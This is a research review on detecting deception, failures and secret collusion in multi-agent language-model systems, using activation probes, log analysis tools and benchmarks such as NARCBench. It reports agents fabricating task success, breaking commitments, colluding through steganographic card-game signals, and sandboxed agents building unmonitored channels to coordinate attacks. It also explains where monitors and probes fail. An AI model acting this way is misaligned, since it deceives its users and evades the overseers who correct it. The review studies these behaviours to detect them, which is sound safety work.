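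Asking an agent for its plan can provide similar evidence without a probe. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted in six repeated games. In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the deviations were described in the private plan. But in a game where someone has to volunteer or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises were in its plan. Shi and colleagues call deviations that appear in the plan self-reported premeditation, because a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

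The results also show why harmful deception should not be defined as breaking a promise. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, five Llama agents typically announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their commitments, yet each earned almost the maximum available from cooperating.

### Predicting deception several steps ahead

A reading taken well before the decision can't just be detecting the next word. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attempted such an early reading with single agents doing office-like tasks instead of playing games. Each agent, running Qwen3-14B, faced an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file. Some reported the problem honestly, while others invented a result or otherwise gave the impression of having succeeded, though nothing in the task told them to deceive.

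For each run, the researchers identified the decisive step, the first at which the agent's behaviour revealed whether the run would be honest or deceptive. They averaged the activations from earlier steps and trained a detector on 1,500 runs, half honest and half deceptive. The detector scored each new run by whether it more closely resembled stored honest runs or stored deceptive ones.

On 500 new runs, the detector had an AUROC of 0.894 using everything before the decisive step, and 0.904 without the seven most recent steps. When the input instead started with the first step of each run and grew one step at a time, the average AUROC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten. At eleven steps, most of the detectors fell back close to chance.

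These results rule out the possibility that the detector is only picking up the final lie itself, but it could still be using other, less interesting signals. By the tenth step, an agent may have searched repeatedly, met several errors or started writing about a workaround. The activations came from the agent's own responses, so they would reflect any of this. Li and colleagues discouraged the detector from relying on differences between types of task, but they didn't compare it with a classifier that reads only the text of the run so far, so it is unclear how much the activations add to an ordinary transcript monitor.

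The evidence for a link to behaviour is stronger here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the researchers also intervened on the activations. They calculated the average difference between honest and deceptive activations within each type of task, and added it at every layer when the detector flagged a run. Of the 216 flagged runs that would otherwise have been deceptive, 121 (56.0%) became honest. Across the whole test set, the share of honest runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%.

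The detector also wrongly flagged 48 of the 250 honest runs (19%), and steering made 13 of those deceptive. In a real workload where most runs are honest, such errors could outnumber the corrections. The paper doesn't report a control with random vectors of the same size, although such vectors sometimes redirected the agent in the Sokoban experiments. The steering result suggests that the direction affects honesty, but it could do so by making the agent more cautious or more likely to stop when it meets an error. Li and colleagues accordingly describe their signals as predictors of behaviour, not as direct evidence of deceptive intent.

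### Intention, role or words

To show that a probe reads an intention to deceive, an experiment would have to keep the role and the visible words the same, take the reading before the decision appears in the text, and check that changing the signal specifically changes the deception. None of these experiments meets all three conditions. The *Among Us* probes could have read the role. The Prisoner's Dilemma probe controlled for the role but probably read the action the agent was about to name. The detector of Li and colleagues worked earlier, but it could have used words and events from the run. Distinguishing an instruction from a decision is even harder in groups of agents that may be colluding.

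*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contextual falsehoods, which contradict something in the transcript, from introspective ones, which can be identified only by knowing what the model believes. This distinction can be used to control for the words in the transcript. An agent that reports a successful test after a tool has returned an error is telling a contextual falsehood, which a careful reader could catch. A model that falsely denies having a hidden goal is telling an introspective one, because the transcript alone doesn't show whether the denial is true.

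They tested the second kind with two models that denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other model's denial was honest. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe that read many layers and tokens still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

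The visible words can't explain this result, but the two models were also trained differently. The probe might have detected that one of them was familiar with the goal, which could be true whether or not that model was lying. Having the model quote the same denial without asserting it would help separate the two explanations. Hollinsworth and colleagues aim only to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They explicitly exclude deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true.

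## Finding the faulty step in a workflow of several agents

When a team of language-model agents produces a wrong result, the hidden variable is the step that caused the failure. The developer has no known answer to check against, unlike an experimenter running a game, who knows every card and role in advance. The usual evidence is a log of what each agent wrote and which tools it called. These logs can run to more than a hundred steps, and agents often keep working after a mistake without flagging it.

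### XAgen: turning a log into a flowchart

Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, interviewed 12 practitioners at one multinational organisation: seven developers, an engineering manager, two research scientists and two domain experts with little AI expertise. One sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. Another struggled to tell whether an error came from an agent or from the ordinary code that processed its output for the next agent. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people who build agent systems. Interviewees asked to see the systems' inner workings while debugging, although some thought summaries would serve end users better.

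XAgen, the tool that came out of the first set of interviews, works with systems built in CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents. It converts the log into a flowchart with a node for each agent, task and tool. When a task finishes, a language model scores the output 1 if it meets the requirements, 0 if it doesn't and 0.5 if this is unclear. A ring on the node shows the average score over past runs. Users can read the reasons for a score, add comments to guide later scoring, edit an agent's prompt and rerun the workflow.

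The judge's prompt includes the task description, the expected output, any expert feedback and the agent's answer, but it has no field for what the agent received from earlier agents. An agent that accurately summarises a bad search result may therefore get a low score for another agent's mistake.

Eight people from the researchers' organisation tried XAgen on two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, one for designing a webpage and one for writing up related research. They rated it above raw logs combined with a commercial dashboard on all four subjective measures, including understanding and usability. They liked the flowchart most and the feedback feature least, partly because sessions lasted only 20 minutes. The study didn't measure how quickly people found errors or whether their corrections were right, and Wang and colleagues list both as future work.

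### One failure, from log to cause

A single log doesn't show whether a failure is typical. A language model's output is partly random, so the same system may succeed on one run and fail on the next. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing repeated runs. The tool aligns runs by "information nodes", points at which the system has obtained something it needs, such as a share price, regardless of how it did so.

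To suggest these nodes, InconLens converts each message from the orchestrator (the agent that assigns work to the others) into a vector representing its meaning. It marks a boundary where two consecutive messages differ enough. A language model then describes each segment, and the developer edits, merges or splits the suggestions.

A developer who had advised on the design used InconLens to diagnose Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The task was to rebalance an investment portfolio. The agents had to read the holdings and cash balance from files, look up share prices and an exchange rate, then write and run a program that listed the trades. None of the five runs finished. The diagnosis went as follows:

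1. The runs had failed at different information nodes, so they probably didn't share a single cause.
2. Some failures were simple, because the file agent hadn't found the right path. But other runs read the files and then stalled while looking for market data.
3. The stalled runs kept sending the web agent back to search websites. Runs that got further had switched to writing a script that fetched the data.
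4. The raw log showed that repeated visits had triggered a reCAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors. The web agent couldn't pass it, and the orchestrator kept requesting more of the same.

The developer proposed giving the orchestrator an explicit signal when an interaction stalls, so that it changes strategy sooner. The explanation behind this proposal fits the log and is specific enough to act on, but Yan and colleagues don't report making the change and rerunning the system. The runs that switched to a script may have differed in other ways, and even they didn't complete the task.

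It's also debatable which step was at fault. One engineer might blame the first blocked visit, while another might blame the orchestrator's later decision to retry. For this reason, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts several expert perspectives on a failure. Five other experts later worked through the same portfolio case with InconLens and reported a low workload, but the study didn't score their diagnoses.

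### How often automatic attribution is right

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set up the standard benchmark, Who&When, with 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. They define the decisive error by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a run τ and a mistake by agent i at step t,

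Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise 0,

where τ′ is the run with that mistake corrected. The answer is the earliest step for which Δ = 1.

The labels come from three experts who read the logs, not from corrected runs. The reading took about 84 hours in total, and the experts settled their disagreements by discussion. They marked between 15% and 30% of their annotations as uncertain. The definition also assumes that every action after the correction is adjusted to be correct. In a real rerun, the agents would choose their own next steps and might make a new mistake.

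In 2025, the best method for identifying the faulty agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the faulty step was right 14.2% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gives newer figures. The table compares them, in percentages, with the 2025 results for GPT-4o when it read the log one step at a time.

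| Judge | Generated teams, agent | Generated teams, step | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 31 | 20 | 34 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

Newer models are clearly better, but on the longer Magentic-One logs they still name the wrong step more than 60% of the time. The ranking among them means little because the percentages match a test set of 28 such logs, so the gap between 39% and 36% is one log. Smaller models do worse. In *ReCast* (2026), three models that judged logs step by step, including GPT-5.6 Luna, scored between 11% and 32% on Who&When and a second benchmark, TraceElephant.

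Finding the faulty step is hard partly because many logs record only what agents produced, not what they received. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites TraceElephant as reporting gains of up to 76.5% when the judge was given full traces. Better logging may therefore help a developer as much as a better judge would.

Another way to get reliable labels is to inject a mistake at a known step, as Who&When Pro does. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a classifier reading the reasoning of one step at a time could identify the faulty step in 95–100% of runs from two agent systems. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% on one of them. The classifier never saw how an error spread, so it must have recognized the injected step from its wording. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find natural mistakes.

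Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of seven small open judge models as they read the failed logs. In logs from the generated teams, the probes found the faulty step in 37–48% of cases, while the best prompt for each model found it in 11–24%. The researchers then identified attention heads (components that select which earlier text to use) that tended to attend to the faulty step. Feeding the step those heads selected into the heads that produce the answer raised one model's step accuracy from 14% to 30%, which suggests that the model's activations contained information that its answers weren't using.

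However, the probes were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues don't compare them with a classifier that uses only each step's position. The best large models also beat every probe by answering the question directly. As with the *AgentDecept* probe, the activations come from a model reading the log, not from the agents that failed.

### When agents exchange vectors instead of text

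All of these methods need agents that write to each other. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) remove most of that text. One version of their system, LatentMAS, has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all running the same model. A language model normally turns its final activations h into a word and then reads that word back in. A LatentMAS agent skips the word and feeds back

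e = hWₐ,

where the matrix Wₐ converts h into the form that the model expects as input. After up to 80 such steps, the agent passes its stored internal state to the next one, and only the solver writes anything. Across nine benchmarks, this was about four times as fast as the same team communicating in text, and slightly more accurate on average. But it leaves a developer with nothing to read between the question and the answer.

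The researchers therefore added a debug mode. Each agent also writes a text answer from the same prompt and incoming vectors, while the next agent still receives only vectors. The text is a parallel attempt at the agent's task, not a translation of the vectors it passed on.

To check whether the text was informative, Zou and colleagues labelled 100 debug texts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and incorrect in 18 of the 20 cases where the answer was wrong. An incorrect text is therefore a useful warning, but wrong answers are much rarer in practice than in this sample, as the same model answered 95.2% of GSM8K correctly. At these rates, 1,000 questions would produce about 43 true warnings and 36 false ones. A confusing question could also explain the agreement, by leading the model to make similar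 mistakes in the text and in the vectors.

One of the paper's examples is a question about toy prices, in which a doll costs "as much as 3 action figures and one red car costs 4 ...". An action figure costs $5, so the doll costs $15, and all the toys together cost $50. LatentMAS answered $54 because it added the price of a red car to the doll. Zou and colleagues trace the error to the refiner, whose debug text contains the wrong sum. But in the critic's text, the doll's price already depended on both the action figures and the red car.

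The critic also wrote that the planner had forgotten to calculate the price of the doll, although the planner's debug text lists that step. The texts don't show whether the step was missing from the planner's vectors or the critic misread them. To test whether the critic caused the error, a developer could replace the critic's vectors with ones from a run in which it understood the sentence, leave the refiner unchanged and check whether the answer becomes $50.

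A theorem in the paper gives another reason to doubt that the text is complete. It assumes that each of a vector's d dimensions can hold one of three values. Expressing m latent steps without loss then takes at least

d m log 3 / log |V|

tokens, where |V| is the size of the model's vocabulary. For the model in the debug study, that is about 471 tokens per step, or nearly 19,000 for 40 steps, while the output limit on GSM8K was 2,048. This is the most the vectors could hold, and the agents may use far less of it. Still, a debug text can't be a full record of the vectors if the paper's assumption is right.

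### From explained steps to an explained failure

In January 2026, Zhu and colleagues argued that explanations of an agent system's individual parts cannot show why a whole run failed. Suppose an engineer has a heat map from the vision model, attention weights from the language model and a log of tool calls. These describe pixels, words and actions, and the engineer has no common scale for judging whether a misread image or a badly chosen tool contributed more to the failure. The effects of an early error may also not appear until several steps later. In a live system, requests from many users overlap, so engineers may not even know which request failed. Zhu and colleagues concluded that engineers need new methods that trace causes through the whole system.

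The portfolio case supports much of this. Each web search was a reasonable step, and the fault lay in repeating it, so an explanation of any one search would have missed the problem. InconLens revealed the pattern by comparing whole runs. But neither InconLens nor XAgen addresses overlapping requests, and both analyze logs rather than the agents' internals, so their output is a hypothesis about the cause.

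Testing that hypothesis doesn't require adding up explanations of the parts. An engineer can restore the run to the point just before the suspected step, change only that step, let everything after it run again and measure

effect = P(success | step changed) − P(success | step unchanged).

Pixels, words and tool calls then don't need a common scale, because the comparison is between the outcomes of whole runs. In the portfolio case, a tester would restore a run after the first blocked visits, have the orchestrator request a script, and compare the results with unedited reruns from the same point. Both the edited and unedited versions need to be repeated, because one success after an edit is weak evidence if the workflow succeeds 40% of the time without it.

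*DoVer* (2025) automates this approach by turning a suspected cause into an edit and checking the edit's effect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the principle in its title, and researchers have since applied it by rerunning edited transcripts of Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model.

Rerunning has practical limits. *DoVer* reports that adding a way to save and restore runs took considerable engineering, and part of its analysis relies on a language-model judge. Websites change between runs, and sent emails can't be recalled. The edit should correct only the suspected mistake, because giving an agent the final answer would make almost any run succeed.

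## Detecting secret collusion from the activations of a group

The agents in the portfolio workflow failed by accident. Agents can also cause harm by cooperating when they should be checking or competing with one another, and each step in the log may then look normal on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't, as when pricing algorithms separately learn that high prices are profitable.

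*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) introduced the term secret collusion for agents that break their designer's rules together and hide this inside messages that look innocent. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography. Secrecy can raise an agent's score even if no agent wants to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent's objective adds a score for the task, g, to a score for obeying the rules, h. Colluding raises g, and it lowers h only if the agent is caught. An agent that colludes undetected therefore gets a higher total than one that plays honestly or colludes openly.

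Secret collusion is a property of a group because the evidence may lie only in how the agents' actions fit together. For example, two stock analysts might secretly agree to get a committee to buy shares in one company. One praises the company, and the other raises doubts about its rivals. An honest analyst could have written either report. The wrongdoing is the agreement, which neither report mentions.

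In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) count a group of two or more agents as colluding if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all of them take a harmful action. They would prefer to also require that the harmful action depended on the communication, but checking this means rerunning the episode with messages removed, which isn't always possible. They point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents confined to sandboxes built their own unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks on a third party. A monitor that reads only the official channel would miss such messages.

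### One probe per agent, one test for the group

The framework that Rose and colleagues propose, HELIOS, has two stages. The first gives each agent a score. The researchers record an agent's activations at the end of its public response and rescale them to a vector z. They then train a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents in the same discussions. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, form a direction d, and agent j's score is

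sⱼ = zⱼ · d.

The second stage combines the scores into a single number and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. This number has to help decide between two hypotheses:

- H₀: nobody colludes.
- H₁: some unknown subgroup colludes.

Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 subgroups with at least two members, which makes 11 for four agents and 247 for eight. If the monitor already suspected one particular subgroup G, and knew how scores are distributed with and without collusion, the best test would be the likelihood ratio

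Λ_G = p_G(s) / p₀(s).

Here p_G(s) is the probability density of the observed scores if G colludes, and p₀(s) is their density if nobody does. No other test with the same false-alarm rate detects collusion by G more often.

When G is unknown, one option is to use whichever subgroup explains the scores best. This is the generalised likelihood ratio,

Λ_GLR = max_{G,θ} p_G(s | θ) / max_{θ₀} p₀(s | θ₀),

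where θ and θ₀ stand for anything else that is unknown, such as how far collusion raises a score. The other option is to average over the subgroups:

Λ_mix = Σ_G π(G) Λ_G.

The weights π(G) sum to 1 and express how plausible each subgroup was beforehand. Without prior information, every subgroup gets the same weight.

Neither option is best in all cases. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, and collusion raises the average score of those involved. The best test for collusion between agents 1 and 2 adds up only their scores. If agents 3 and 4 are the colluders instead, that test flags the group no more often than it would if nobody were colluding. The best test for agents 3 and 4 likewise misses collusion between agents 1 and 2, so no single test is best for both pairs. Rose and colleagues say more cautiously that they know of no test that is the most powerful against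 every possible subgroup, and they doubt that one exists, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows.

*Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) compares taking the maximum with averaging on a related problem, that of detecting a raised stretch in a noisy sequence of measurements. It shows that the maximum is optimal only for the shortest stretches and can lose considerable power on longer ones. The average is optimal for all but the shortest stretches, where it is only slightly worse. By analogy, the maximum should suit detecting a pair of colluders in a large crowd, and the average should suit detecting a big coalition.

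Rose and colleagues tested five ways of combining the agents' information. Two are special cases of the generalised likelihood ratio:

- **Peak Suspicion** is the highest score in the group. It follows from assuming that one colluder's score stands out.
- **Deception Split** is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest. It follows from assuming that exactly two of four agents collude.

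In an invented example with two groups, the first group's scores are 3.0, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, so its Peak Suspicion is 3.0 and its Deception Split is 1.6 − (−0.2) = 1.8. The second group's scores are 1.9, 1.8, −0.6 and −0.9, so its Peak Suspicion is 1.9 and its Deception Split is 1.85 − (−0.75) = 2.6. The first group is therefore more suspicious than the second by Peak Suspicion but less suspicious by Deception Split.

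The other three are heuristics. The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier trained on four summary statistics of the scores, such as their range. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and trains a classifier on all their activations together. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores.

HELIOS also includes a rule for testing repeatedly during a conversation, which is needed because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The monitor starts with W₀ = 1 and multiplies W by a new evidence value Eₜ at each step, so Wₜ = Eₜ Wₜ₋₁. When nobody is colluding, Eₜ must average at most 1, whatever has happened so far. The chance that W ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so raising an alarm when W reaches 100 keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole conversation at or below 1%. Rose and colleagues left large-scale tests of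 this rule to later work.

### NARCBench

To test these statistics, they built a benchmark called NARCBench, with four agents in each run and three tiers of tasks.

- **Core** has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields. The agents discuss a choice for three rounds and then vote. In the collusion version, two of them receive a secret motive and first talk in private. In one case, a hospital's largest donor wants a liver transplant to go to the patient with the weaker medical claim.
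- **Transfer** has six other kinds of teamwork, including code review, news writing and the stock analysis described above. Each has six scenarios, run with and without collusion.
- **Stego** has 20 blackjack games, also run both ways. One colluder keeps track of whether the remaining cards favour the players and signals this to a partner through ordinary table talk. Each pair invents its own code beforehand. In one game, complaining about the weather told the partner to sit out the next hand.

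The researchers trained the probes and classifiers separately for each of four open-weight models, using Core alone, and applied them unchanged to the other two tiers. On Core fields left out of training, four of the five methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 with every model. The fifth, Activation Alignment, scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The table gives the AUROC on Transfer, then on the card game.

| Group statistic | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | gpt-oss 20B |
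|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

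For every model, the best method reached 0.99 or 1.00 on the card game. But an operator has to choose a method before seeing the results, and the wrong one could fail to detect collusion. With gpt-oss, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Activation Alignment, however, was no better than chance on Transfer with Qwen3.

Results on Transfer also look different at a fixed threshold. With Llama, the strongest of the four models, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This figure is rough because the tier has only 36 honest runs per model, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms.

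Language models that read only the table talk had trouble detecting collusion in the card game. Qwen3 caught 1 of the 20 colluding games. Claude Sonnet 5, given no hint of what to look for, flagged every game, including the honest ones. Given examples from Core, which the probes were trained on, it caught 11 of the 20 with no false alarms. Given examples of card counting that used other codes, it caught all 20, again with no false alarms. The table talk therefore contained enough evidence to expose the colluders, but a model reading it needed to know what kind of scheme to expect, while the probes did not.

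### Collusion that nobody had instructed

Every colluder in NARCBench had been told to collude, so Rose and colleagues also tried their Core-trained probes on another research group's task, in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A limit on message length prevents the agents from sending enough to check the work properly, but they sometimes approve it anyway. At least one agent did this in 229 of 480 rounds.

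The probes transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the three methods based on the agents' scores were at chance, between 0.49 and 0.51. It is also unclear what the two better methods detected, because Claude Sonnet 5 found explicit reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 cases. The rest may have been poor judgement rather than a deliberate bargain.

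A second test imitated the sandbox incident, with agents that could share a forbidden solution on a message board. Only four agents in 1,152 runs posted one. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four positive cases are too few to support a conclusion. The researchers also applied probes trained on one model to the activations of another, after cutting the longer vectors to fit.

The drop may have occurred because the probes had learned to recognise the instruction to collude. To guard against this, the researchers had varied the wording between scenarios and kept the instruction in each colluder's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives at the start) and out of the final prompt. They also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, but it could not.

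These precautions don't rule out the possibility that the instruction was the probe's cue. A model's activations at the end of a response depend on everything earlier in its context, including the system prompt. The control probe could not test this possibility because neither half of the honest agents had received the instruction. The *Among Us* probes had a similar weakness, since they could have detected the role in the prompt.

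### Agents who received the instruction and refused

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) added the missing comparison with agents who were told to collude and didn't. It reused the 50 Core scenarios with committees of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B. At some point in the discussion, one or more agents received a secret brief. If at least two did, they could also exchange private messages, which the monitor didn't see.

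The refusers received the same brief and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying that they had decided not to go along, and they then declined in private. Other groups resembled colluders in different ways. Some agents coordinated privately for an honest purpose, some openly declared a preference, and some committees faced open pressure over costs. Mohsin and Rahman tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data.

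They first used Rose and colleagues' method to train a probe on colluders and honest agents from the same episodes. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.46, no better than chance.

They then tested a second published detector, AcMAS. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, designed it to measure how far an agent's activations h lie from the average for normal agents, μ:

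δ = 1 − cos(h, μ).

The detector raises an alarm when δ passes a threshold, and Xu and colleagues reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94. Their code wasn't available, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of the agents who were coordinating honestly, compared with 19% of ordinary committee members, so like the probe, it mostly detected who had received a private brief.

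One remedy is to include refusers and the other look-alikes in training as negative examples. The resulting "hard-negative" probe caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained a note that the colluders' prompts lacked, so the probe could succeed by detecting the brief and whether the note was present.

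To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief, the note and the private messages from the context and reran the model on the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeat tests, it fell to 0.75 on a code-review task, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. The instruction therefore accounted for most of the signal, though somewhat less in the repeats.

Part of the fall may have a different cause, because the probe's training data included no colluders' messages without a brief in the context. But two other results support the main explanation. The probe raised an alarm in 59% of cases where colluders received the brief but made no private deal and didn't vote for the target, compared with 90% when colluders acted and 5% for refusers. And when the probe ran live during the discussion, it usually raised the alarm in the round when the brief arrived.

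### What each comparison can show

A probe's high score doesn't show which difference between two groups it has used, as with the coin and the end wall. The table follows Mohsin and Rahman's reasoning about the possible differences in each comparison. What the agents write also differs in every row, because it depends on all the other factors.

| Groups compared | What else differs | What a high score could reflect |
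|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers, with the brief, note and private messages removed | Nothing in the context | Only what the agents wrote |
| Agents told to collude who did and did not act | Decision | The decision |
| Agents given a free choice who joined and refused | Decision | The decision |
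| Agents with a collusive goal trained into them and agents trained on honest replies | Weights, goal, decision | The goal, the decision or another trace of training |
| Any groups, scored after the vote | The outcome | The outcome |

The published results use the comparison in the first row, which counts every instructed agent as colluding, so it can't distinguish the instruction to collude from the decision to do so. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.54.

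No row isolates the decision completely. In the fourth and fifth rows, the agents' own choices determine their groups. Those who join may have faced a scenario in which the dishonest option was easier to defend, and a probe could detect that instead. Mohsin and Rahman therefore rely on conclusions that several rows support.

### Scores taken after the vote

Outcome leakage occurs when a detector's input already contains the result it is supposed to predict. Mohsin and Rahman counted collusion as successful when every colluder voted for the target option. A rule that raises an alarm whenever anyone votes for that option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without using any activations, but it detects nothing before the vote. Two language-model judges given the public discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

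The remedy is to score each episode before the vote and include every attempt, successful or not. In the new benchmark, 412 of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the others would have removed the cases in which a committee resisted the colluders, which an operator would presumably also want to know about.

Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues write that they averaged Core activations over the three rounds of discussion, but elsewhere they refer to activations from the final phase, when the agents vote. They kept only the 36 of the 50 Core collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination, so the Core results don't show how well the probes detect failed attempts.

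### When the colluders say nothing in public

Comparing probes with monitors that read the conversation is misleading if the conversation contains no evidence of collusion, yet researchers often justify probes by showing that they beat such monitors. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of all successful attempts.

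To estimate how much a reader could learn from the public record, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of 60 sampled messages. They then trained a classifier, which they call a stance oracle, on every agent's position in every round. They treat its performance as an upper limit for text monitors. The table compares detectors before the vote, on all 1,000 attempts and 1,900 episodes without collusion.

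| Detector | Recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stance oracle | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Rose and colleagues' recipe, retrained | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Classifier using words and word pairs | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Hard-negative probe | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The hard-negative probe even caught 77% of the attempts in which no colluder had argued for the target, because it had indirect access to the brief, which the text monitors were not given. Its lead over them therefore comes mostly from extra information and is little evidence about whether activations are easier to read than text.

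But the stance oracle isn't an upper limit on what text monitors can catch. Two of the text monitors in the table caught four or five times as many attempts, so the messages must contain clues beyond the option each message supports, such as tone or hedging. Mohsin and Rahman didn't try the largest commercial models as judges. Claude Sonnet 5's success in the card game, once it had suitable examples, suggests that a stronger judge might find more.

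### Does the group statistic help?

If collusion is a property of a group, a statistic that uses the whole group should do better than one that looks only at the most suspicious agent. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with two statistics that work for any number of colluders. One is a version of the generalised likelihood ratio. It adds up the evidence from every agent whose score looks more like a colluder's than an honest agent's. The other searches for the subgroup C that stands out most from the remaining agents R:

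S(C) = (average score in C − average score in R) / √(1/|C| + 1/|R|).

The square root corrects for size, since the average of a small group varies more by chance.

Neither the likelihood ratio nor the subgroup search improved detection over taking the highest single score. With the hard-negative probe and a 1% false alarm rate, the highest score caught 86% of attempts, the likelihood ratio caught 85%, and the subgroup search caught 76%. The group statistics were more useful for identifying the colluders. Before the vote, the subgroup search identified them almost perfectly without being given the number of colluders.

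These results fit the finding that the probe detects the brief. If every colluder has a brief that the probe can recognise, a monitor can detect the group from a single agent, and the agents who stand out are the ones who received the brief. A harder test of group statistics would use colluders whose individual scores rise only slightly, so that a monitor could detect them only by combining their scores.

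Larger groups may also make detection harder. Rose and colleagues repeated their experiment with eight agents, two of them colluding. With Qwen3 on Transfer, Peak Suspicion fell from 0.84 to 0.51 and Deception Split from 0.88 to 0.58. Results on the card game stayed at or near 1.00.

### Reading the decision itself

To test whether the activations also contain an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the brief and told them they could choose whether to go along with it. Under strict labels, 674 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these two groups can't rely on the brief to distinguish them, because every agent received it.

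This "decision probe" separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. In the original committees, it separated instructed colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, which fell to 0.73 after the researchers removed the brief. The hard-negative probe scored 0.61 on the same test. When the researchers labelled joiners by their votes alone, the decision probe's AUROC dropped to 0.62, so the result depends on the definition of joining.

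The 0.73 is evidence that something about the agents' choice can still be detected without the instruction. Going by the table, though, the score can reflect only what the agents wrote. Agents who have joined a scheme may argue differently from those who have refused, and a text classifier given the same messages might detect some of that difference too.

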